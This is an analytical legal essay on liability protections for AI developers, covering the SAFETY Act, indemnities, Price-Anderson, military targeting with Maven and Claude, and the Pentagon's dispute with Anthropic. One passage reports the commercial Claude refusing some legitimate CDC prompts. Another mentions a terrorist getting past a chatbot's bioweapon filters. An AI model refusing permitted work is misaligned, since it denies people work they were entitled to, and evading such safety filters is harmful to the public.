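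The cap therefore depends on the insurance market. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a reported figure of about $300 million for OpenAI's total coverage and finds that specialist AI policies stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer. If insurers think a model is too risky to cover for much, its developer could have a lower cap than the maker of a metal detector, whose risks are well understood.

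Besides capping liability, designation limits what victims can recover. They cannot recover punitive damages or interest for the years before judgment. They can recover for pain and suffering only if they were physically hurt, and each defendant pays only its own share of those damages. The court also subtracts compensation from other sources, so a widow with $3 million in losses and $1 million in life insurance could probably claim only $2 million. Her case must go to federal court, although the court would still mostly apply state law.

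Certification is a further approval that gives the seller a presumption that the government contractor defense applies. Before certifying a technology, the Secretary reviews its design and decides whether it will perform as intended, conforms to the seller's own specifications, and is safe for its intended use. The *Boyle* test requires the government to have approved the specifications for something it was buying, but a certified seller gets the presumption even when its customer is a stadium or a shopping mall.

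A victim can defeat the presumption only with evidence that the seller acted fraudulently or with willful misconduct when it submitted information to the Secretary. Showing that the seller's safety analysis was honest but careless would not be enough. Showing that the seller discovered a serious flaw a year after certification and told nobody apparently would not be enough either, because that is not misconduct in the application. *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (Inside Government Contracts, 2015) describes guidance in which Homeland Security took a similarly generous view of the certificate, though no court had yet tested the Act.

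The seller does have continuing duties. According to *Benefits To Your Company*, a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) page, designations typically last five years. DHS can terminate one if the seller fails to certify that it has kept up its insurance, and a seller can lose protection by significantly changing the technology without notifying DHS. An AI developer that retrained a certified model every two months would have to decide each time whether the change was significant, and it might discover a mistake only after an attack.

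These protections apply only if the Secretary determines that an act of terrorism has occurred. The event must be unlawful, cause harm in the United States (or to certain American aircraft and ships), and involve weapons or other methods intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. The definition does not include a political motive.

### MGM sues the victims

On October 1, 2017, a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired into the crowd at a country music festival and killed 58 people. MGM Resorts owned the hotel and the concert venue. More than 4,400 people brought claims against it, according to *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*, an account by MGM's lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson.

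Contemporary Services Corporation, the company MGM had hired for security at the festival, had SAFETY Act protection, but MGM itself did not. In July 2018, MGM sued the victims in federal court. MPR News' *MGM files lawsuits denying liability over Las Vegas shooting* (2018) counts more than 800 defendants in California and more than 200 in Nevada. MGM sought no money from them, only a declaration that it owed them nothing, on the grounds that the Act allows suits only against the seller of a protected technology and not against its customers.

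The text gives this reading some support because it limits the federal claim to injuries caused by sellers. The Secretary had never called the shooting an act of terrorism. This was a difficulty for MGM, which argued that a court could make that finding instead. Homeland Security responded on its website that the Secretary had the authority to decide, had not done so, and was reviewing the matter (Pashkoff, 2018, *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism*). Brian Finch, a lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting*, thought MGM was drawing "far too broad of a circle" around the Act.

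No court ruled on MGM's reading of the Act. In October 2019, before either side had to hand over evidence, MGM agreed to pay up to $800 million, of which its insurers would cover up to $751 million. It is hard to tell whether the Act reduced the settlement. If MGM's reading is right, a hospital or airport that buys a protected AI system could avoid all lawsuits after an attack, and victims could sue only the seller, whose liability is capped.

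The case also shows how much depends on one official, the Secretary, who decides whether an attack was terrorism. That finding may cut off the victims' compensation, but without it, a company that sold its product in reliance on the Act may be exposed to liability. The Secretary makes the decision after the attack, when everyone knows which companies and victims it will affect.

### The Evolv scanners

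Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from harmless belongings. In March 2022, it announced that its Express scanner had received SAFETY Act designation, and told investors and customers that designated products had undergone rigorous review against Homeland Security's performance standards (Evolv Technology, 2022).

In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of deceiving its customers about what the same scanner could do. Evolv had allegedly advertised that it would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, and cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. Schools made up half of Evolv's business, and more than 800 of them had its scanners. According to the complaint, the scanners missed weapons and flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, a student was stabbed with a seven-inch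 knife that had reportedly gone through a scanner undetected. When school officials raised the sensitivity, half of the alarms were false.

Akin Gump's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices* (2024) notes that the FTC's case against Evolv was the sixth in a campaign against deceptive AI claims. Evolv settled without a finding that the allegations were true. It agreed to let certain schools cancel their contracts and not to misrepresent its accuracy or test results.

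Homeland Security and the FTC could both have been right. A scanner can be useful against a gunman with a rifle and still miss knives, and designation does not require the finding of safety and performance that certification does. But a school principal reading about a rigorous federal review would probably not have made these distinctions. The designation gave Evolv a selling point even though it had little to do with the everyday risks at a school.

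The designation also did not prevent the FTC from acting, because the SAFETY Act limits claims for damages after terrorism and does not restrict advertising regulators. It probably would not have helped Evolv against a suit by the stabbed student either, since nobody had declared the stabbing an act of terrorism. The FTC case apparently did not harm Evolv's standing with Homeland Security for long. Evolv Technology's *Evolv eXpedite Achieves SAFETY Act Designation* (2026) announced in June that an AI bag scanner had been added to the list, which already included the Express.

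### Indemnities for unusually hazardous work

A contractor that cannot get a cap on its liability may ask the government to promise to pay any claims against it. Federal officials usually have to refuse. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids them from committing the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, unless another law allows it. An open-ended indemnity makes such a commitment, because nobody knows whether it will cost nothing or $10 billion. An official who knowingly breaks this rule can go to prison for up to two years, so a contracting officer is unlikely to give an AI company an indemnity that no other law allows.

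Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorize agencies to make contracts for national defense without regard to many of the usual rules. An executive order extends this authority to indemnifying contractors against risks that are "unusually hazardous or nuclear". Under Part 50 of the federal procurement rules, a contractor requesting indemnity has to define the risk, explain how the contract exposes it to that risk, and disclose its insurance. The head of the agency must approve the indemnity personally.

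In 1998, the Secretary of the Army approved an indemnity for the maker of the military's anthrax vaccine. The risks it covered included both direct harm, in the form of severe reactions, and the possibility that the vaccine would not protect everyone who received it. An AI developer could similarly ask for an indemnity in case a model that screens for incoming missiles misses one.

The indemnity covers only losses that fall within the defined risk and that insurance does not pay. The standard clause sets no overall dollar limit. It excludes losses caused by willful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's principal officials, but not losses caused by a junior engineer's misconduct or by ordinary carelessness.

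Victims lose no legal rights. They can sue the contractor, demand its documents and seek full damages, and they are more likely to be paid because the Treasury backs the judgment. The public bears the cost instead of the developer. A court can still find the developer at fault, so it remains accountable in the sense that it must explain its conduct, but the judgment may barely affect its finances.

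### Obeying a government order

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president order companies to put defense contracts ahead of their other work. Customers whose orders are delayed as a result could sue the company. The Act therefore provides that nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act or omission that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

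This immunity has no dollar limit, and companies do not have to apply for it. When a company is immune, the victim recovers nothing from it. The immunity covers only compliance with the order, so a developer that went beyond the order or ignored part of it would lose protection for what it did on its own account. Congress must periodically renew the president's power to issue such orders, but the immunity provision itself has no expiry date.

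It is unclear how far the immunity extends beyond claims by customers whose orders were delayed. The question came up in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), another case about Agent Orange. Two of its makers, Hercules and Wm. T. Thompson, had paid about $18.8 million and $3.1 million toward the veterans' settlement and wanted the government to reimburse them. They argued that by ordering the herbicide under the Defense Production Act and dictating its formula, the government had implicitly promised to cover their losses.

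The Supreme Court disagreed. It doubted that any contracting officer would have made such a promise, because the Anti-Deficiency Act would have forbidden it. Congress had also provided Public Law 85-804 for contractors who wanted an indemnity. The companies also relied on the Defense Production Act's immunity, but the Court replied that a defense against liability is not a promise to reimburse a company that pays anyway. By settling, Hercules and Thompson had given up the chance to test that defense. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented and would have let them try to prove that the government had made an implied promise.

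The government had urged a much narrower reading, under which the immunity protects a company only from customers whose orders it delayed or displaced. The Court left that question open. If the president ordered a developer to give the Navy priority on its computers, and a hospital's AI service went down for a day as a result, the developer would have a good defense against the hospital under either reading. If the order instead required the developer to supply a model, and the model gave a sailor fatal advice, the developer would argue that the death resulted indirectly from compliance. The sailor's family would answer that the order did not require a defective model. The family would win this point on the government's reading, and judges may be sympathetic to their argument, given the insistence in *Hencely* on the very thing the government directed.

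### The Price-Anderson Act

Utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants in the 1950s without affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Insurers had no record of reactor accidents to base prices on, and a bad accident could cost them more than they had ever paid out. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now requires operators of commercial reactors to carry insurance and limits what they owe after a nuclear accident.

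According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), ordinary insurers provide the first layer of money for a reactor accident, about $500 million, and the nuclear industry collectively provides the second, about $13 billion. Reactor owners do not pay the $13 billion in advance, but if an accident at one plant exhausts its insurance, the owners of all the others have to contribute. Each owner therefore has a financial interest in how its competitors run their plants.

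The government is only loosely the third layer of coverage that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes. In 1957, the government promised $500 million on top of $60 million in private insurance, but Congress later replaced that promise with the industry pool. For commercial reactors, Congress is now committed only to reviewing any accident that exceeds the first two layers and doing what it finds necessary to compensate the public. After a $20 billion accident, those layers would pay about $13.5 billion, and victims would have to rely on a future Congress for the other $6.5 billion.

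The Act also channels liability to the operator. The operator's insurance and the industry pool cover anyone liable for the accident, including a reactor's designer or the supplier of a faulty valve, so victims do not have to work out which of a dozen companies can pay. If regulators declare the accident extraordinary, victims also do not have to prove negligence, because the operators must waive most of their defenses. Victims get these benefits in exchange for the cap, and the SAFETY Act offers them nothing similar. The cap still applies when the operator's ordinary carelessness caused the accident.

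The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst American nuclear accident so far, came nowhere near the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap. It cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, and regulators decided that it did not qualify as "extraordinary" under the Act. The Act's record is therefore good for accidents of that size, but it provides almost no evidence of how the Act would handle the catastrophes for which Congress designed it.

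### Copying Price-Anderson for AI

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar arrangement for catastrophic AI losses. It argues that one defect in a widely used model could injure thousands of businesses at once, and insurers cannot spread a risk that hits all their customers together. Its version would have about $500 million of private coverage, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, with the government covering losses above both. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes a similar case and adds that a government can demand something in return for promising in advance to cover the worst losses.

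The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on what counts as an accident. A release of radiation comes from a known site, and instruments can measure it. An AI catastrophe might be a wave of thefts by copies of a model running on rented computers, or a bad update that stops payments at 4,000 companies. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a Price-Anderson model for fields as different as health care and self-driving cars, where many losses would be separate injuries rather than one disaster. A scheme covering all of these would be closer to general insurance for the industry.

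CSIS recognizes the problem and wants the statute to specify the kind of model failure, the size of loss and the official who certifies the event. As a warning, it cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack. The dispute involved about $1.4 billion, and the parties didn't settle until January 2024.

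AI also may not need a backstop yet. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that fears about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is developing. CSIS replies that in that case the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a promise to cover extreme losses can affect how companies behave even if the government never pays. CSIS itself also wants Congress to wait for data on losses before putting the scheme into effect.

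### What could cover a frontier model today

An agency could indemnify a frontier developer under Public Law 85-804 without new legislation, provided the contract serves national defense and the agency head accepts that the risk is unusually hazardous. A model that helps control weapons could plausibly qualify, unlike an office assistant. The Defense Production Act could also protect a developer now, but only while the developer was carrying out an order under the Act.

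The SAFETY Act already covers software. In 2015, the Department of Homeland Security certified products from FireEye, a cybersecurity company. A general-purpose chatbot would be unlikely to meet the requirement for a specific antiterrorism purpose, but a version modified to screen orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous viruses might well qualify.

A more ambitious developer could apply for SAFETY Act approval of the filters that stop its chatbot from helping people make biological weapons. If a terrorist got past them, the developer would argue that it had deployed an approved technology in defense against the attack. The statute caps "all claims against a Seller" arising from such an attack, so the developer might also argue that the cap covers faults in the underlying model. No court has considered this argument, and it is open to Finch's objection to MGM's argument. But it is a more realistic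 route to protection than waiting for Congress to copy Price-Anderson. The SAFETY Act would not limit liability for an accident, such as one caused by a model failing to respond to a pressure alarm, because there would be no act of terrorism.

The Price-Anderson Act could cover an AI developer if a reactor operator used the developer's model in its control room and the model contributed to a nuclear accident. The operator's insurance and the industry pool would then extend to the developer, as they would to the supplier of a valve. Congress would have to pass a new law to provide similar coverage for any other kind of AI disaster.

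There is no public report that a frontier developer has applied for SAFETY Act protection or a Public Law 85-804 indemnity for a general-purpose model. This is weak evidence that none has, because *Regulations to Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2006) provides for confidentiality in SAFETY Act applications, and defense contracts often stay private.

The Trump administration says it opposes special liability protection for AI developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that the "best way to guarantee safety" is to hold AI creators liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). A week later, Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, reported that Bessent had again refused to let the government shield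 the companies from liability. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that this policy relies on existing law, which offers few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes harm. Bessent's position makes a new statute less likely for now, but the head of a defense agency could still sign an indemnity without a vote in Congress.

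## Military use of AI models: who decides and who answers

Armed forces seldom use an AI model in the form its developer sells. Another company, the integrator, builds the model into a larger system, commanders decide what the system is for, and operators act on what it shows them. When a strike kills the wrong people, each of these parties can blame another. Two events this year bear on how much of the blame belongs to the developer. On February 27, the Trump administration cut off Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of its model, Claude. On February 28, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab.

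### From the model to the missile

The American military used the Maven Smart System to help choose many of its targets in Iran. Maven grew out of a project that the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir soon became the main contractor, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Officers can plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that Maven takes in output from large language models such as Claude. A language model is therefore only one component of the system, alongside satellite images and the military's own intelligence files.

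In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), a Newsweek analysis, O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first-day total averages about one target every 86 seconds. Presumably many teams worked at once and no single officer faced that pace. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators have very little time to check whether a proposed target is legitimate, and that mistakes will follow.

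### The school in Minab

According to O'Connor, 156 people died at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, including 120 children. Other totals range from 123, in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026), to more than 170, in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). The weapon appears to have been a Tomahawk cruise missile, which neither Iran nor Israel has, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The United States had not publicly admitted responsibility as of September, and the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation as of November 26.

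The school building was fenced off from a neighboring military base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that watchtowers had disappeared, the school had three public entrances, and its walls were blue and pink.

The explanation for the strike is less certain because it comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry. They told the Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding still labeled the building a military target when the coding reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television summary of American press reports, adds that American analysts had apparently noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. It also reports that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and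 expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

Claude's part is the least clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. Both could be true, since a model can rank or summarize a list of targets without adding the school to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision (Stan, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, 2026).

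### Blame along the chain

Amodei's ignorance is plausible. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model it has delivered. According to the order, Claude Gov, the version for national security users, gives prompts a risk score that Anthropic cannot access. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before it goes into use, without Anthropic's supervision.

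These facts are a good answer to the claim that Anthropic should have stopped this strike, but a weaker one to the charge that it sold a fallible model for use where it would never learn about the model's mistakes. Without that information, Anthropic would have trouble claiming that the model was safe.

A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the data the military puts into its software or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Palantir also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This position is strong if the contract made the government responsible for the data. But if officers expected Maven to catch old information, someone gave them that idea or failed to correct it. The training materials and the contract would show whether Palantir had any part in this, but neither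 is public.

Larry Lewis, who used to advise the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and so they don't get them. Palantir could say that its customer never ordered a check for stale data. That argument might persuade the public, but it could hurt Palantir in court, because under *Hencely* a supplier generally can't use the contractor defense if its specifications didn't address the alleged defect. Palantir now emphasizes civilian protection in its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), which may make it harder for the company to argue later that protecting civilians was never its job.

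The commanders can say that the building was already labeled as military when they received the target. Semafor's sources thought reviewers with only the old information had little reason to doubt the label. The intelligence agency can say that its analysts had noticed the school, and blame the people who never connected the databases. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has less of an excuse. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, and Hegseth sharply reduced it soon after taking office, according to Michigan Public (2026). No one can know whether a full-sized office would have found the school, but finding such places was part of its purpose.

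All these excuses are hard to check because outsiders seldom learn which strikes involved AI. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm. The investigation compared the two years before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilian deaths from 25 to 79, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The figures do not prove that AI caused the increase, since President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities shortly before Maven arrived. But they make it difficult for a vendor to claim that its product has already made war safer for civilians.

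### The moral crumple zone

The operator who approves a strike is the easiest person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the companies behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

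Two of Elish's examples are the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a light in the control room led operators to think a valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so pilots who seldom flew by hand at that altitude suddenly had to. The operators and pilots made mistakes, but Elish argues that the engineers and managers who had put them in that position got much less attention.

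Amodei's answer about Minab, that a human makes the final decision, puts responsibility on that person. Most lawyers and officers would want it there, because the laws of war require human judgment about what is a legitimate target. But a reviewer can exercise judgment only with enough time, some independent information and the authority to refuse. If the reviewer sees only a building labeled as military and has to move on to the next target, their approval is a weak check. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* likewise argues that human analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

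Sometimes human operators really are at fault. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by the overwhelmed crew, who believed the plane was descending toward them although the ship's computer showed it climbing. Former officials told Newsweek that the AI systems in the Iran war also largely did what their makers had programmed them to do.

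So far, no individual operator has publicly taken the blame for Minab, so the case does not fit Elish's pattern exactly. It looks more like the problem of many hands, because no one person was responsible for the old data, separate databases and hurried reviews. But the phrase "over-reliance on AI" in the leaked findings does resemble a crumple zone, because it makes the failure the users' fault, when the system's design or the pace their commanders set may have left them little choice but to rely on it.

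### Could the families sue?

A suit against the US government would almost certainly fail. The Federal Tort Claims Act's combatant-activities exception covers a wartime strike, and a second exception bars any claim "arising in a foreign country". The Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that this second exception covers any injury suffered abroad, even if officials made the mistake in the United States. The military can pay foreign civilians for some accidents under the Foreign Claims Act, but not for harm from combat.

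The *Vincennes* disaster led to a case much like the one the Minab families might bring. Relatives of some of the passengers sued both the government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis air-defense system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit dismissed all their claims. It held that the exception applied even though Congress had not declared war, and that the manufacturers owed the victims no duty of care because the exception was meant to rule one out. In 1996, the United States settled a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families. Iran would struggle to bring a similar case now, because its claim relied on civil aviation treaties and on a 1955 friendship treaty that the United States has since ended.

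A suit against Palantir is less likely to fail than it was before *Hencely*, which rejected a broad immunity for battlefield contractors. That ruling weakens the part of *Koohi* that protected the manufacturers. The families would argue that the military ordered targeting software but never ordered Palantir to leave out a check on the age of the data. Palantir would answer that the claim is about the strike, which the military did order. A judge could reasonably accept either argument.

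Even if the suit went ahead, the families would have to prove that a warning on the screen would have stopped the missile. Most of the evidence is probably classified, and the government could invoke the state-secrets privilege to withhold it. Anthropic's link to the harm is less direct than Palantir's, and the families would first have to show that Claude had anything to do with the school being on the list. The families seem unlikely to recover anything from either company.

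### Anthropic's two limits

The day before the strike, the government and Anthropic had split over a different question about military AI. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users already had looser rules than the public and could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence or plan offensive cyber operations. Their rules still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

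In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

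The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The immediate disagreement was therefore more about who had the right to rule out such uses than about any planned operation. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are in tension because together they treat the company as both dangerous and indispensable.

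Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. A formal designation followed on March 3. The next day, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

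OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said that the contract allowed all lawful purposes but referred to existing law and policy on surveillance and human control of weapons, and that it would keep its own technical safeguards. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to employees that later leaked. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work a few days earlier. The developers that accepted this standard have thus left a good deal to the government's reading of the law, though how much depends on contract wording that the public has mostly not seen.

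### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts (Anthropic, 2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The statute concerned sabotage by adversaries and did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

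On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on the second designation, upholding the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks that the Pentagon thought the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority relied on a 2018 procurement law and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

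The rulings conflict less on the technology than they seem to. Lin found that Anthropic could not tamper with a model after delivering it, but a concern about design could still apply to the next model, which Anthropic would train itself. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at oral argument. That description fits every developer's models, so it cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

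On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The company argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but Lin's ruling rejects the wider ban.

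### What "any lawful use" changes

The best argument for the clause is democratic, because voters can remove a president and Congress can investigate a war, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, grants that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Anthropic accepted part of this argument when Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

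There is also a practical argument against letting companies limit military use of their models. A Pentagon official said that Anthropic had expected the military to call it in real time for permission to exceed one of its limits. An officer facing a missile attack cannot wait for a company's permission. If five suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, a commander might need a lawyer to work out which model to use. Limits can also block people they were not meant to stop. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

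The clause is weak because it depends on the word "lawful". The government usually decides for itself what the law allows in war and intelligence, often in secret, and a court may never review the decision. The clause also doesn't distinguish moral vetoes from restrictions that are closer to engineering advice. An aircraft maker that tells pilots not to exceed a certain speed is not making military policy. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was partly engineering advice, because it concerned what Claude could do reliably. His objection to surveillance was more political, so the democratic argument against it is stronger.

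The clause also affects liability, which mostly went undiscussed in the dispute. Suppose a contract forbids autonomous weapons, but an army lets the model choose targets without human approval, and it mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher. The developer can show that its customer broke the contract, and a court might treat this misuse as the main cause of the deaths. If the contract allows any lawful use, the developer loses that argument. It would have to show that it had warned the army about such errors, or argue that the attack was unlawful and therefore outside the clause. Few companies would want to make the second argument, because it would mean accusing their largest customer of a war crime.

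The clause also does little for the contractor defense, because it permits many uses without requiring any particular design. Signing it may even hurt a developer in a tort suit, since the developer can hardly call a use unforeseeable after agreeing to every lawful one. But the clause does help the developer argue in public that an elected government chose the use and had every right to. Because military victims rarely get into court, that public argument may well help the company more than the legal one.

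Anthropic's limits were only written terms, and they did not keep the developer responsible either. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see whether the military obeyed them. They also would not have applied to Minab, if Amodei is right that human approval kept the strike within the rules. The dispute was only about two uses that the Pentagon said it did not plan. Both sides accepted the use that may have contributed to the deaths of 120 children.

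### Grok and the government's interest in its suppliers

A government that depends on a company's model may go easier on that company in other matters. xAI's model, Grok, is the most useful test of this so far. In January 2026, people used Grok on the social network X to make sexualized images of real women and of children. That month, Britain's media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general all opened investigations, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks.

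The timing shows that the investigations did not deter the Pentagon from adopting Grok, but it does not show that the adoption softened the investigations. The regulators belonged to other governments or to a U.S. state and had no stake in the Pentagon's contracts. Federal officials had more reason to be lenient, but nobody can measure the effect without knowing how they would have treated a company that sold them nothing.

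A lawsuit in Mississippi provides more direct evidence. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over the natural gas turbines that power one of xAI's data centers. In June, the Justice Department intervened and asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it threatened national security because xAI supports military operations, as Akram-Boshar reports in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (2026). The Pentagon's chief AI officer declared that Grok was running in Maven for purposes "including targeting" and had features that no other frontier model offered.

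In this case the government said it was helping its supplier because it was a customer. The suit was about turbines, not Grok's behavior, so the benefit extended well beyond the product the military was buying. The claim that Grok was unique also matters, because a customer that believes it has no substitute has more reason to keep its supplier from being shut down. Still, the administration might have backed Musk, or data centers in general, without any military contract. And the Justice Department can only make the argument, since a judge decides whether to accept it.

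Anthropic's treatment shows that selling to the military does not always protect a developer. The government tried to cut Anthropic off from every defense contractor when Claude was already in use in classified systems. A large customer can protect a supplier or ruin it, and in these two cases the government helped the company that accepted its terms. This gives developers a reason to avoid disagreeing publicly with the Pentagon, including about what their models cannot safely do.

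### The military exclusion in European law

The European Union's AI Act would not close these gaps. Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by public bodies or private companies. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the Act's preamble says international law is the better framework for weapons and military operations.

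The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a developer sells one general-purpose model to both hospitals and armies, the Act still covers its civilian business. The developer must still document the model and, if it is among the most powerful, assess and reduce serious risks. The Act also covers a military system that a contractor converts to police work. But a targeting system that a European army uses only for war is exempt from the risk management, record-keeping and human oversight that the Act requires for an AI system that screens job applicants. A European family in the position of the parents in Minab would have to rely on national law, the laws of war and whatever terms the army had put in its contract.

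## What government testing agreements promise and what they disclaim

While the Pentagon was trying to shut Anthropic out of defense work in 2026, the Commerce Department kept its agreement to test the company's models. Nick Patience, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the episode proved a vendor could face sanctions despite working with government evaluators. Whether cooperation protects a developer from anyone outside government depends partly on the testing agreements, which promise little, and partly on what the public thinks a government test means.

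### From two developers to five

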